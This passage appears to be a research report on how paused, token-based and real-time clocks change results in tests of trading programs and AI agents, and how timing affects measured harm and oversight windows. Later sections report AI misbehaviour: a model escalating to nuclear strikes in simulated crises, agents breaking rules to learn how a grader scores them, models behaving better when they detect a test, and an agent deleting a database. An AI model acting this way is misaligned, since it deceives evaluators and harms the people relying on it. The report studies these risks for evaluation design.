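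In 2018, Cartlidge and Cliff drew a different lesson from the fault. In the 2011 markets, it seemed to harm people only when the programs were fast, so they suggested that people trading at a similar speed can dampen a program's odd behaviour. If so, an evaluator who tested the faulty programs only at 10 seconds would have missed most of the damage. But in the markets of 7 March, programs with the same fault earned less than people at every speed, which is evidence against this reading. The 2011 results come from seven markets, too few to outweigh that evidence.

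A July 2016 pilot study at the University of Nottingham's campus in Ningbo, China, gives the idea some independent support. It used a different trading program on a different platform and let the programs make offers at a loss. Prices settled as expected when the programs acted every 10 seconds but did not settle at the equilibrium when they acted every 0.1 seconds. This would be a clear case of slowing that hides a failure, but the 2018 chapter describes the study only briefly and doesn't report the number of markets or any measurements.

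Cartlidge and Cliff also see a parallel in the collapse of Knight Capital, an American trading firm. On 1 August 2012, its new software made 4 million trades in 45 minutes and lost $440 million. They suggest that the market might have absorbed the errors if the software had traded more slowly. That is plausible, but slower trading would also have given Knight's staff more time to stop the software, so a smaller loss would not show that the market had absorbed the errors.

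The flawed experiments may also have influenced the wider debate. According to the 2018 chapter, Johnson and colleagues cited the laboratory work as support for their theory, reporting that the market was efficient with slow programs and inefficient with fast ones. That description fits the 2011 markets but not the corrected ones, where traders earned 98.4 per cent of the available profit with the fastest programs and 98.3 per cent with the slowest.

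### When faster programs earned less

Peng, Shachat and colleagues (*Speed Traps*, 2020) tested speed under different market structures in a much larger experiment. They recruited 746 students at Wuhan University and ran 17 kinds of market, nearly all of them eight times. Each session had eight trading periods of two and a half minutes. Fast programs acted about once a second and slow ones about once every five seconds.

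Some of the Wuhan markets had equal numbers of people and programs on each side, as in Bristol. Trades between two people or two programs made up 64 per cent of the total with fast programs and 52 per cent with slow ones. This supports the main Bristol finding, although the Wuhan programs used a different pricing method, Zero Intelligence Plus (ZIP), which adjusts a trader's profit margin in response to other offers and trades. It also makes a sharp boundary at human reaction time less likely, because the fast programs in Wuhan were about as fast as the 1-second programs in Bristol, which had shown no clear departure from 50 per cent.

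Speed may not explain the whole difference in Wuhan, because the slow programs also ignored rejected offers, while the fast ones used them to adjust their prices.

In these balanced markets, fast programs did better than people as buyers but worse as sellers. They did far worse when they filled one whole side of the market. The table gives the share of all available profit that each side captured when trading against people.

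| Side of the market | People | Slow programs | Fast programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six buyers facing six sellers | 50% | 53% | 17% |
| Six sellers facing six buyers | 49% | 43% | 14% |
| Two sellers facing six buyers | 61% | 62% | 25% |
| One seller facing six buyers | 76% | 86% | 33% |

A single seller should have an advantage, yet the fast program captured only a third of the profit when it was the only seller. Peng and colleagues attribute such results to impatience. Suppose a program sells goods that cost it 200, starts at a price of 300, and cuts the price by 2 each time it acts without making a sale. After 50 seconds, a program that acts every second has cut its price to 200 and has no profit left, while one that acts every five seconds has only come down to 280. A buyer who waits will therefore pay much less to the fast program. The result depends on how quickly the program concedes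 relative to how long people will wait, so slowing only the program changes it.

The fast programs improved with practice. When all six buyers were programs, human sellers had an advantage over sellers who faced other people. According to the researchers' statistical model, that advantage shrank by about 50 units of experimental currency each period, from about 810 in the first to about 460 in the eighth. A test that stopped after one period would therefore have exaggerated the programs' weakness.

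No flash crashes were reported in the Bristol or Wuhan experiments, but experiments in Melbourne did produce them. Participants there could use trading programs. As Peng and colleagues note, Asparouhova and colleagues (2019) found that flash crashes in their experimental asset market occurred mainly when automated trading was present. Markets with and without programs differ in more than speed, so this comparison can't show whether the same programs would have caused fewer crashes if they had acted more slowly.

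### A simulator that ignores computing time

Speed can also change the result when no people take part. In *Which Trading Agent is Best?*, Rollins and Cliff (2020) compared four trading algorithms in two versions of the same simulated market. ZIC, the simplest, picks a random price that cannot make a loss. ZIP adjusts its profit margin, and AA is the Adaptive-Aggressive method from the Bristol experiments. GDX, the most elaborate, estimates how likely traders are to accept each possible price and plans several steps ahead.

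On each turn, the original simulator, BSE, picks a trader at random, waits for its decision, passes any order to the exchange and lets every trader update its information. It then moves the simulated clock forward by a fixed amount. With 40 traders, that amount is 25 milliseconds, whether the algorithm needed 1 millisecond of real time or 10 seconds. The market can't change while an algorithm is computing, so BSE in effect uses a paused clock.

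In the new version, TBSE, each trader runs on its own thread. The processor switches rapidly between threads and gives each a roughly equal share of its time, so a simple algorithm can finish one order and start another while a complicated algorithm is still working on its first. The exchange handles orders in the sequence they arrive.

Suppose a seller offers a unit at 100, and the next best offer is 103. Two buyers see the offer at 100 at the same moment, but one needs 1 millisecond to respond and the other needs 10. In BSE, each has an equal chance of going first. In TBSE, the faster buyer takes the unit at 100, and by the time the slower buyer's order arrives, the best offer is 103. The slower buyer may have chosen an excellent price for the market 10 milliseconds earlier.

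For each pair of algorithms, the researchers ran 500 sessions at each of 19 mixes, from one trader in 20 using the first algorithm to 19 in 20. An algorithm won a session if its traders made more profit on average.

| Pair | Wins when traders take turns (BSE) | Wins when traders run in parallel (TBSE) |
|---|---|---|
| AA against ZIC | 7,095 to 2,405 | 7,370 to 2,130 |
| AA against ZIP | 7,581 to 1,739 | 4,383 to 5,117 |
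| GDX against ZIC | 5,517 to 3,988 | 4,300 to 5,199 |
| GDX against ZIP | 6,538 to 2,962 | 2,574 to 6,926 |

Three of the four results reversed. GDX went from winning 69 per cent of its sessions against ZIP to winning 27 per cent, and even lost to an algorithm that picks prices at random. Each pair of figures should add to 9,500, but three do not. The largest discrepancy, 180 sessions in the turn-taking contest between AA and ZIP, is far too small to change who won.

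Rollins and Cliff summarise the change as a new ranking of ZIP, AA, ZIC, GDX, which replaces the established order of AA, GDX, ZIP, ZIC. They inferred part of the new ranking because they had not yet tested AA against GDX or ZIC against ZIP. With parallel traders, AA still beat ZIP when few traders used AA, but it lost when more than half did.

In *Methods Matter*, Cliff and Rollins (2020) ran the missing pairs and added two even simpler programs. One of them, GVWY, always offers its client's limit price, with no profit margin, but it can still make money when a better offer is already waiting. In the more realistic tests, it consistently beat two of the adaptive algorithms.

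TBSE has weaknesses too. The time an algorithm needs depends partly on how well it is programmed, and a trading firm could run GDX on faster hardware. TBSE also differs from the turn-taking simulator in several ways besides computing time, including how often each trader can act and how orders reach the exchange. To isolate the effect of computing time, researchers could keep the turn-taking simulator and move its clock forward by the time each algorithm needs, letting other traders act in the meantime.

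The same problem affects any simulation in which the environment waits for a decision. Suppose changes arrive at random, on average *T* seconds apart, and a program takes *c* seconds to decide. The chance that something changes before it finishes is:

1 − e^(−*c*/*T*)

If a program takes 10 milliseconds to compute a decision and prices change once a minute on average, the chance that the price changes before the program acts is about 1 in 6,000, so an evaluator can safely ignore computing time. If prices change every 20 milliseconds on average, the chance is 39 per cent. A simulator that stops the market during each decision reduces the chance to zero. This test favours programs that take a long time to decide, and it cannot reveal failures that begin when a program acts on an outdated price.

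### From trading programs to AI agents

An evaluator could overlook the effect of slowing a system. In the Bristol markets, someone who compared only the prices at 0.1 and 10 seconds would have concluded that speed made no difference, although the programs traded with different partners at the two speeds. In the Wuhan markets, speed helped programs in one role and hurt them in another, so no simple correction can convert slow results into fast ones.

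None of these experiments slowed everything equally. Researchers could do that in a market made up only of programs and check whether the win counts stayed the same.

The numbers from these experiments do not transfer to AI agents. The trading programs could do little except choose a price, and in most experiments a fixed limit prevented them from trading at a loss. An agent like the one at PocketOS can search for an access token or delete a database. The researchers could also calculate the correct market price in advance, but evaluators rarely have such an exact standard for an agent's work.

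The people in these markets were also competitors, and nobody had the job of noticing a faulty program or the power to stop it, so the results cannot show how speed affects an intervention window. The 10-second programs gave people more time to accept an offer, which is a much simpler task than recognising that an agent has gone wrong.

An AI agent's speed is also harder to change without affecting its decisions. The Bristol researchers could make a program wait longer without changing its pricing method, but developers often make an AI agent faster by using a smaller model or letting it reason for less time. To vary only the timing, an evaluator can delay the same model's finished answers or change how far the environment advances while the model computes.

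## AI models tested under running and paused clocks

Many tests of AI agents pause the environment while the model computes, as the turn-taking market simulator did for trading algorithms. The pause makes little difference to most coding tasks, because a file usually stays the same until somebody edits it. It matters more when an agent has to buy a ticket before an event sells out, because nobody else can buy one during the pause. Pausing the environment is an extreme case of slowing one part of a system and leaving the rest alone.

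Several research groups have run the same tasks with the environment paused and with it running. They measured whether agents completed the tasks but not whether the agents caused harm, so applying the results to harmful failures requires further argument.

### Three clocks

Inference latency is the time a model takes to produce its next output. A test's clock rule sets how much time, Δ*t*, passes in the environment while the model does this.

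| Clock | Time that passes during a decision | What affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Wall clock | Δ*t* = the actual latency | The model, its hardware and how busy the servers are |
| Paused clock | Δ*t* = 0 | Nothing |
| Token clock | Δ*t* = *n* / *κ* | How much the model writes |

Here *n* is the number of tokens, including reasoning tokens, the model generates before it acts, and *κ* is the number of tokens that count as one simulated second.

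A simulator that advances frame by frame can imitate a wall clock by stopping for the computation, measuring how long it took, and then skipping ahead. Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, did this in a simulation in which agents rescue objects from fire, flood and wind. They multiplied the latency *t* by the frame rate and rounded up:

*F* = ⌈ *t* × frames per second ⌉

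At 30 frames a second, a computation of 2.5 seconds costs 75 frames, during which the fire spreads and the agent stands still.

Under a token clock with *κ* set to 64, an answer of 640 tokens takes 640 / 64 = 10 simulated seconds, however fast the server generates it. Under a wall clock, the same answer would take 3.2 seconds from a server that generates 200 tokens a second and 16 seconds from one that generates 40.

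A paused clock stops only while the model computes. The environment usually advances by a fixed amount of time after each action, so an agent that takes too many actions can still run out of time.

### The same tasks under all three

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 tasks that an agent can fail by acting too late. Thirty take place on imitation websites and 20 in games. In one task, the agent must win a live auction for no more than $3,600, and in another it steers a moving snake towards five apples. The agent receives a new screenshot every simulated second. If more screenshots appear while it is still computing, it then receives only the latest one.

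The researchers tested 12 models under the wall clock and six of them under all three clocks. For the token clock, they set *κ* to 64, which allows an action and a sentence or two of reasoning in one second. They ran the six models at low and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model thinks before it answers. The table gives the share of tasks that two of these six models completed, with wall-clock figures from the first of three runs.

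| Model and reasoning effort | Paused clock | Token clock | Wall clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low | 62% | 44% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 70% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 60% | 54% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 70% | 34% | 24% |

With 50 tasks, the 95 per cent interval around the 70 per cent result runs from about 56 to 81 per cent, so chance can't plausibly explain the drop when the environment starts to move. Smaller gaps are less certain, such as Gemini's 10-point difference between the token and wall clocks at high effort, which amounts to five tasks.

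More reasoning helped all six models when the clock was paused. Under the token clock, it hurt Claude and Gemini but raised the score of another model, Kimi K3, from 24 to 36 per cent. Under the wall clock, all six models did worse with more reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live's average over three runs fell from 13.3 to 10.7 per cent, and the other five models' scores fell by about 3 to 7 points. Tang and colleagues describe the effects under the token and wall clocks as mixed, but the wall-clock results for these six models are more consistent than that. Their example of a wall-clock improvement, Flash Live's rise from 6 to 8 per cent, comes from its first run alone. Three other models that the researchers tried at both reasoning settings gained about a point from the higher one.

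A game of Gomoku, in which players try to place five stones in a row, shows how much the clocks can differ. Each move had a 10-second limit. Gemini 3.8 Flash mentioned the limit in its reasoning but kept rechecking coordinates. Its first move took 1,501 tokens and 12.52 seconds, so it ran out of time. At 64 tokens a second, a token clock would have recorded 23.5 seconds. A paused clock would have recorded no time, and the move would have counted.

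Slow answers do not account for every failure. The researchers had an AI judge assign a main cause to each of 2,326 failed runs under the wall clock. It attributed 19 per cent to thinking for too long, 13 per cent to acting or waiting at the wrong time, and 9 per cent to losing track of a change in the environment. Most of the rest involved errors such as clicking in the wrong place, or runs that never finished. Some of the unfinished runs may have been timing failures, because the judge's instructions put delays caused by slow servers in the same category.

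The models were also slower than people in these tests. Human volunteers acted about every 0.87 seconds in the games and succeeded 72 per cent of the time. Agents took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds per action, and the best succeeded 31.7 per cent of the time. An agent that makes one decision every few seconds can still cause harm faster than an observer can react. At PocketOS, a single request did all the damage.

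### Bombs, phones and video games

In *GPTNT*, Parekh, McCallum and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of agents on the video game *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*. One agent can see a bomb and the other has the instructions for defusing it, so they have to exchange messages. The bomb explodes if the countdown ends or the agents make three mistakes. In the paused version, the countdown stops while the models compute and drops by three seconds each time the agent with the bomb takes a turn.

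*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated smartphone with email, a calendar and other apps. One set of tasks depends on timing. For example, an agent has to ask colleagues who is ordering a cab, wait three minutes for an answer, and order one itself if nobody replies. The researchers ran this set normally and in an "instant" mode that removes the time the model takes to generate its answers.

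*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RealtimeBench, a different test from Tang's despite the nearly identical name. It has 180 tasks in six types of game. The paper compares GPT-6.1-sol, which took an average of 19 seconds to respond, with Jev, a model that picks from a list of options and took about half a second. While a model computes, the game keeps following the model's last command. A snake that moves every 667 milliseconds would go about 28 squares in its old direction before GPT-6.1-sol could turn it.

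| Test | What the figures measure | Paused | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTNT | Bombs with one puzzle that agents defused, average of five models | 24.4% | 9.5% |
| Gaia2 | Time-sensitive tasks completed by Claude 4 Sonnet | 26.7% | 8.1% |
| Gaia2 | Time-sensitive tasks completed by GPT-5 at high effort | 34.4% | 0% |
| RealtimeBench | Progress in games, out of 100 | GPT-6.1-sol ahead of Jev in five of six games | Jev ahead, 13.51 to 1.51 |

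In these tests, as in Realtime-Bench, pausing the clock usually raises scores, and models that reason at length tend to gain the most. In Gaia2, GPT-5's overall score rose from 18.2 to 34.6 to 42.1 per cent as its reasoning effort increased from minimal to low to high, while its score on the time-sensitive tasks fell from 5.2 to 2.3 to 0 per cent.

Pausing can also change which model performs best. Gemini 3 Flash defused the most single-puzzle bombs in real time but came third when the countdown paused. Zheng and colleagues found a larger change in ranking in their simulated fires. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first of ten agents when the fire paused while the model responded, saving 77 per cent of the objects' value, but ninth when the fire kept burning, saving only 10 per cent. A simple rule-based program that answers almost instantly saved 33 per cent with pauses and 35 per cent without them.

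The tests differ on how much of the difficulty comes from time pressure. On GPTNT's full bombs, which have three or four puzzles, the five models defused none of 50 in real time and only two of 50 when paused, so most of the difficulty came from something other than time pressure. Pausing may have helped so little partly because the researchers had turned off extended reasoning. In early trials, models often spent more than 4,000 tokens on it each turn, which took about a minute, and a pause helps most when a model would otherwise spend that long thinking. The clock is also not the only difference between the two versions of GPTNT, since agents take turns in the paused version but can act at the same time in the running one.

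### Judgement, speed and hardware

When an agent in GPTNT runs out of time, the puzzle may have been too hard for it, or it may have produced the right answer too late. Pausing the countdown distinguishes these explanations because it separates the model's judgement from the speed of the servers that run it.

A wall-clock result also depends on conditions that another laboratory cannot easily reproduce. Tang and colleagues reached their models through several online services. In three runs under identical settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 16, 14 and 24 per cent of the tasks, although ordinary randomness in its answers may explain much of that spread. Froger and colleagues had to allow for server failures and request limits, so they paused the simulated phone during each response and then advanced it by the generation time. The same model's response time can also vary greatly. She, Zhang and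 colleagues (2025) report in *Learning to Wait* that agents waiting for a computing job sometimes answered at once and sometimes reasoned for longer than the job took.

A company about to deploy an agent, however, needs to know whether it will act in time on the servers it will use, and a paused test can't measure that. Latency also depends partly on the model, as Parekh and colleagues point out, because a model that writes at length takes longer on any server. Removing all latency from a test therefore hides a real weakness in the model as well as differences in hardware.

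The token clock is a compromise that penalises a model for writing too much but not for running on a slow server. However, the number of tokens per second is arbitrary, and changing it can change the ranking. At low effort, Claude Opus 5 led Kimi K3 by 44 to 24 per cent when 64 tokens counted as one second. When Tang and colleagues raised the rate to 128, Kimi led by 58 to 56 per cent. Using a single rate also leaves out differences in speed between models, since a large model usually takes longer per token than a small one on the same hardware.

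Evaluators can test at several speeds to avoid relying on an arbitrary one, as with any slowed system. Pan and colleagues also ran their games at 1.5 times and twice the normal speed. Scores generally fell as the games got faster, though not with every increase in speed.

The gap between paused and running results may shrink as developers change how they train models. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small language model on the games Frogger and Snake. They used a token clock, which advances the game one step after a fixed number of tokens, whether or not the model has finished. At 400 tokens per step, a 400-token answer takes one step, and at 50 it takes eight. When the researchers cut the number of tokens per step from 400 to 50, a model trained in games that paused while it answered lost at least 97 per cent of its reward. A model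 trained in games that kept running, at gradually increasing speeds, lost 18 per cent on tasks like those in its training and 31 per cent on unfamiliar ones.

Schneider and colleagues also note that a running clock is equivalent to a paused one if the steps are far enough apart, because every answer arrives before anything changes. A test with a running clock is therefore realistic only if its environment changes as often as the one in which the agent will work.

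### From missed deadlines to harm

An agent usually does no harm by failing to buy a ticket, but it does harm by succeeding at a harmful task, so a lower success rate under a running clock could mean either more danger or less.

Pausing the clock while an agent decides what to do can hide harmful errors caused by outdated information. Suppose an agent confirms that a backup exists, then spends 20 seconds deciding to delete the original. If the clock is running and a scheduled program removes the backup during those 20 seconds, the deletion destroys the data. Pausing the clock would keep the program from running in that time, so the backup would still be there and the deletion would do no lasting damage.

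One run of Realtime-Bench comes close to this. GPT-5.6 Sol closed bookings for two cancelled cruises, as the task required, but an order update then reopened one. The model received the changed screen six seconds later, waited ten seconds and moved on, leaving customers able to book a cruise that would not sail. Latency was not the whole problem, since the model had the new information and overlooked it. But the error could arise only because the website kept changing after the model had finished with that cruise.

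Time pressure can also cause errors, because an agent that knows time is passing may skip a check it would have made if the environment had been paused. A paused test would then overstate how carefully the agent works when time is short.

A paused test can also overstate the danger by showing an agent completing a harmful plan that it would be too slow to complete in use. For example, a plan that takes 40 decisions at 15 seconds each needs ten minutes. If the agent's access token expires after five minutes, the agent would lose access about halfway through. Under a paused clock, the token would last and the harm would look certain.

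GPTNT offers some indirect evidence for this. When the countdown ran in real time, 34 per cent of failures on the full bombs came from making three mistakes, and the rest from running out of time. When the countdown paused, mistakes caused half the failures. For GPT-5.2, the share caused by mistakes rose from 10 to 67 per cent. The pause apparently gave the models time to take more wrong actions before the countdown ran out.

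Both effects can occur in the same test. Suppose an agent completes a harmful plan in 20 of 100 paused runs. When the environment keeps moving, only five of those plans finish in time, but outdated information causes eight new harmful errors. The total falls from 20 to 13, so an evaluator who compared only the totals would conclude that the paused test overstated the danger, and would not notice that the paused test also missed eight errors.

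The 15 plans that ran out of time offer little lasting reassurance, because a faster server could let the agent finish them without any change to the model. The paused result is therefore useful for judging what an agent might do next year, even if it exaggerates the danger today.

A paused clock also distorts the intervention window. Suppose ten decisions separate the first visible sign of a failure from the harm, and each takes four seconds to compute and one second to carry out. In real time, the observer has 50 seconds to intervene. On the paused clock, only 10 seconds pass, so an observer who needs 30 seconds would seem too late. Evaluators can correct for this by recording the latency of every decision and adding it back. This works if the agent would have made the same decisions in real time.

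### Nuclear crises with and without deadlines

A more direct approach is to count harmful choices under different time limits. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, the two opposing models announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a score that the models could not see. Scores start at 125 for threatening moves with nuclear weapons, 450 for using tactical nuclear weapons and 850 for threatening strategic strikes. Full strategic war scores 1,000.

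Nine games had no explicit deadline and twelve had one. Payne recorded the highest escalation level each model reached in each game. GPT-5.2's median was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. It reached full strategic war in two of the deadline games, but only because random accidents in the simulation raised its less extreme choices to that level. Claude Sonnet 4's median, however, stayed at about 850 in both conditions.

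GPT-5.2's games are evidence that a test without a deadline can miss dangerous behaviour. Someone who had watched it only in open-ended games would have thought it unusually restrained, as its opponents did. In one game, it showed restraint for 18 turns, then chose an expanded nuclear campaign on the 19th and final turn.

Payne's study is weaker evidence about speed. The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, such as a struggle for a regime's survival, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate their effect from the rest of the story. The sample is also small, since GPT-5.2 played only eight games with a deadline. A known last turn also changes the incentives, because a losing player has nothing to gain from waiting and the opponent has no later turn to retaliate. A model with unlimited time to think might escalate for the same reasons.

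The models in effect had unlimited time, because Payne counted his deadlines in turns and the crisis did not advance while a model computed. His experiment therefore used a paused clock, and it shows that pausing keeps thinking from using up time, but a deadline still influences a model that knows about it.

Other researchers treat time as one of several pressures that might lead an agent to break rules. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) proposes that pressure arising within a task, without a hostile user, can lead an agent to put finishing the task ahead of safety rules. *PropensityBench* (2025) grades the closeness of a deadline in 11 levels, from no deadline at level 0 to one already passed at level 10. At level 7, the agent has between one and eight hours left. Telling a model how much time remains is different from letting that time pass, but a scale like this could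 show whether misconduct increases gradually or appears suddenly near the end, which Payne's two conditions could not.

An experiment could separate the two by giving the same agent the same task in four conditions.

| | Environment paused | Environment running |
|---|---|---|
| No stated deadline | The agent's judgement alone | Adds outdated information |
| Stated deadline | Adds awareness of the deadline | Adds both, and the chance of actually finishing late |

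Payne's games belong in the left-hand column. Realtime-Bench and the similar tests compared the two columns but did not count harmful choices. To fill in the whole table, evaluators would need a task that offers a harmful shortcut, such as skipping a required approval. They would also have to record attempts separately from completed harm, because otherwise an agent that tried the shortcut too late would look the same as one that never tried.

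### When the model knows that it is a test

The clock can also affect behaviour by revealing that the environment is artificial. Developers and outside evaluators have reported that recent models sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test, and that some models behave better when they do. How often this happens and how much it affects behaviour vary between models and scenarios. A model may also recognise a test without saying so, so counting these remarks gives only a rough estimate of how often models recognise tests.

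AI models do not always behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were taking a test, and many of them broke rules to learn how a grader would judge them.

In the tests of running and paused clocks, the researchers told the models which setting they were in. Tang and colleagues explain in their instructions which clock applies, and Parekh and colleagues tell their agents whether each action uses up a fixed amount of time or the countdown runs while they think. This is fair to the models, which could not otherwise know how long they can reason. But the paused and running conditions therefore differ in their instructions as well as their timing, and a model told that its environment pauses while it reasons has good reason to think it is in a simulation.

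This probably matters little for a ticket-buying task, because the model has no reason to perform worse in a simulation, but it could change the result of a test of harmful behaviour. If an agent takes a dangerous shortcut less often under a paused clock, the extra time may have improved its judgement, or the agent may have learned from the instructions that someone was watching.

Leaving out the explanation would not fully solve the problem, because an agent could still notice that the computer's clock had stopped while it was thinking. Evaluators can at least measure the effect by running the environment in real time for two groups of agents and telling only one group that the environment pauses. Any difference in how often the agents choose the shortcut would then come from what they believed about the clock.
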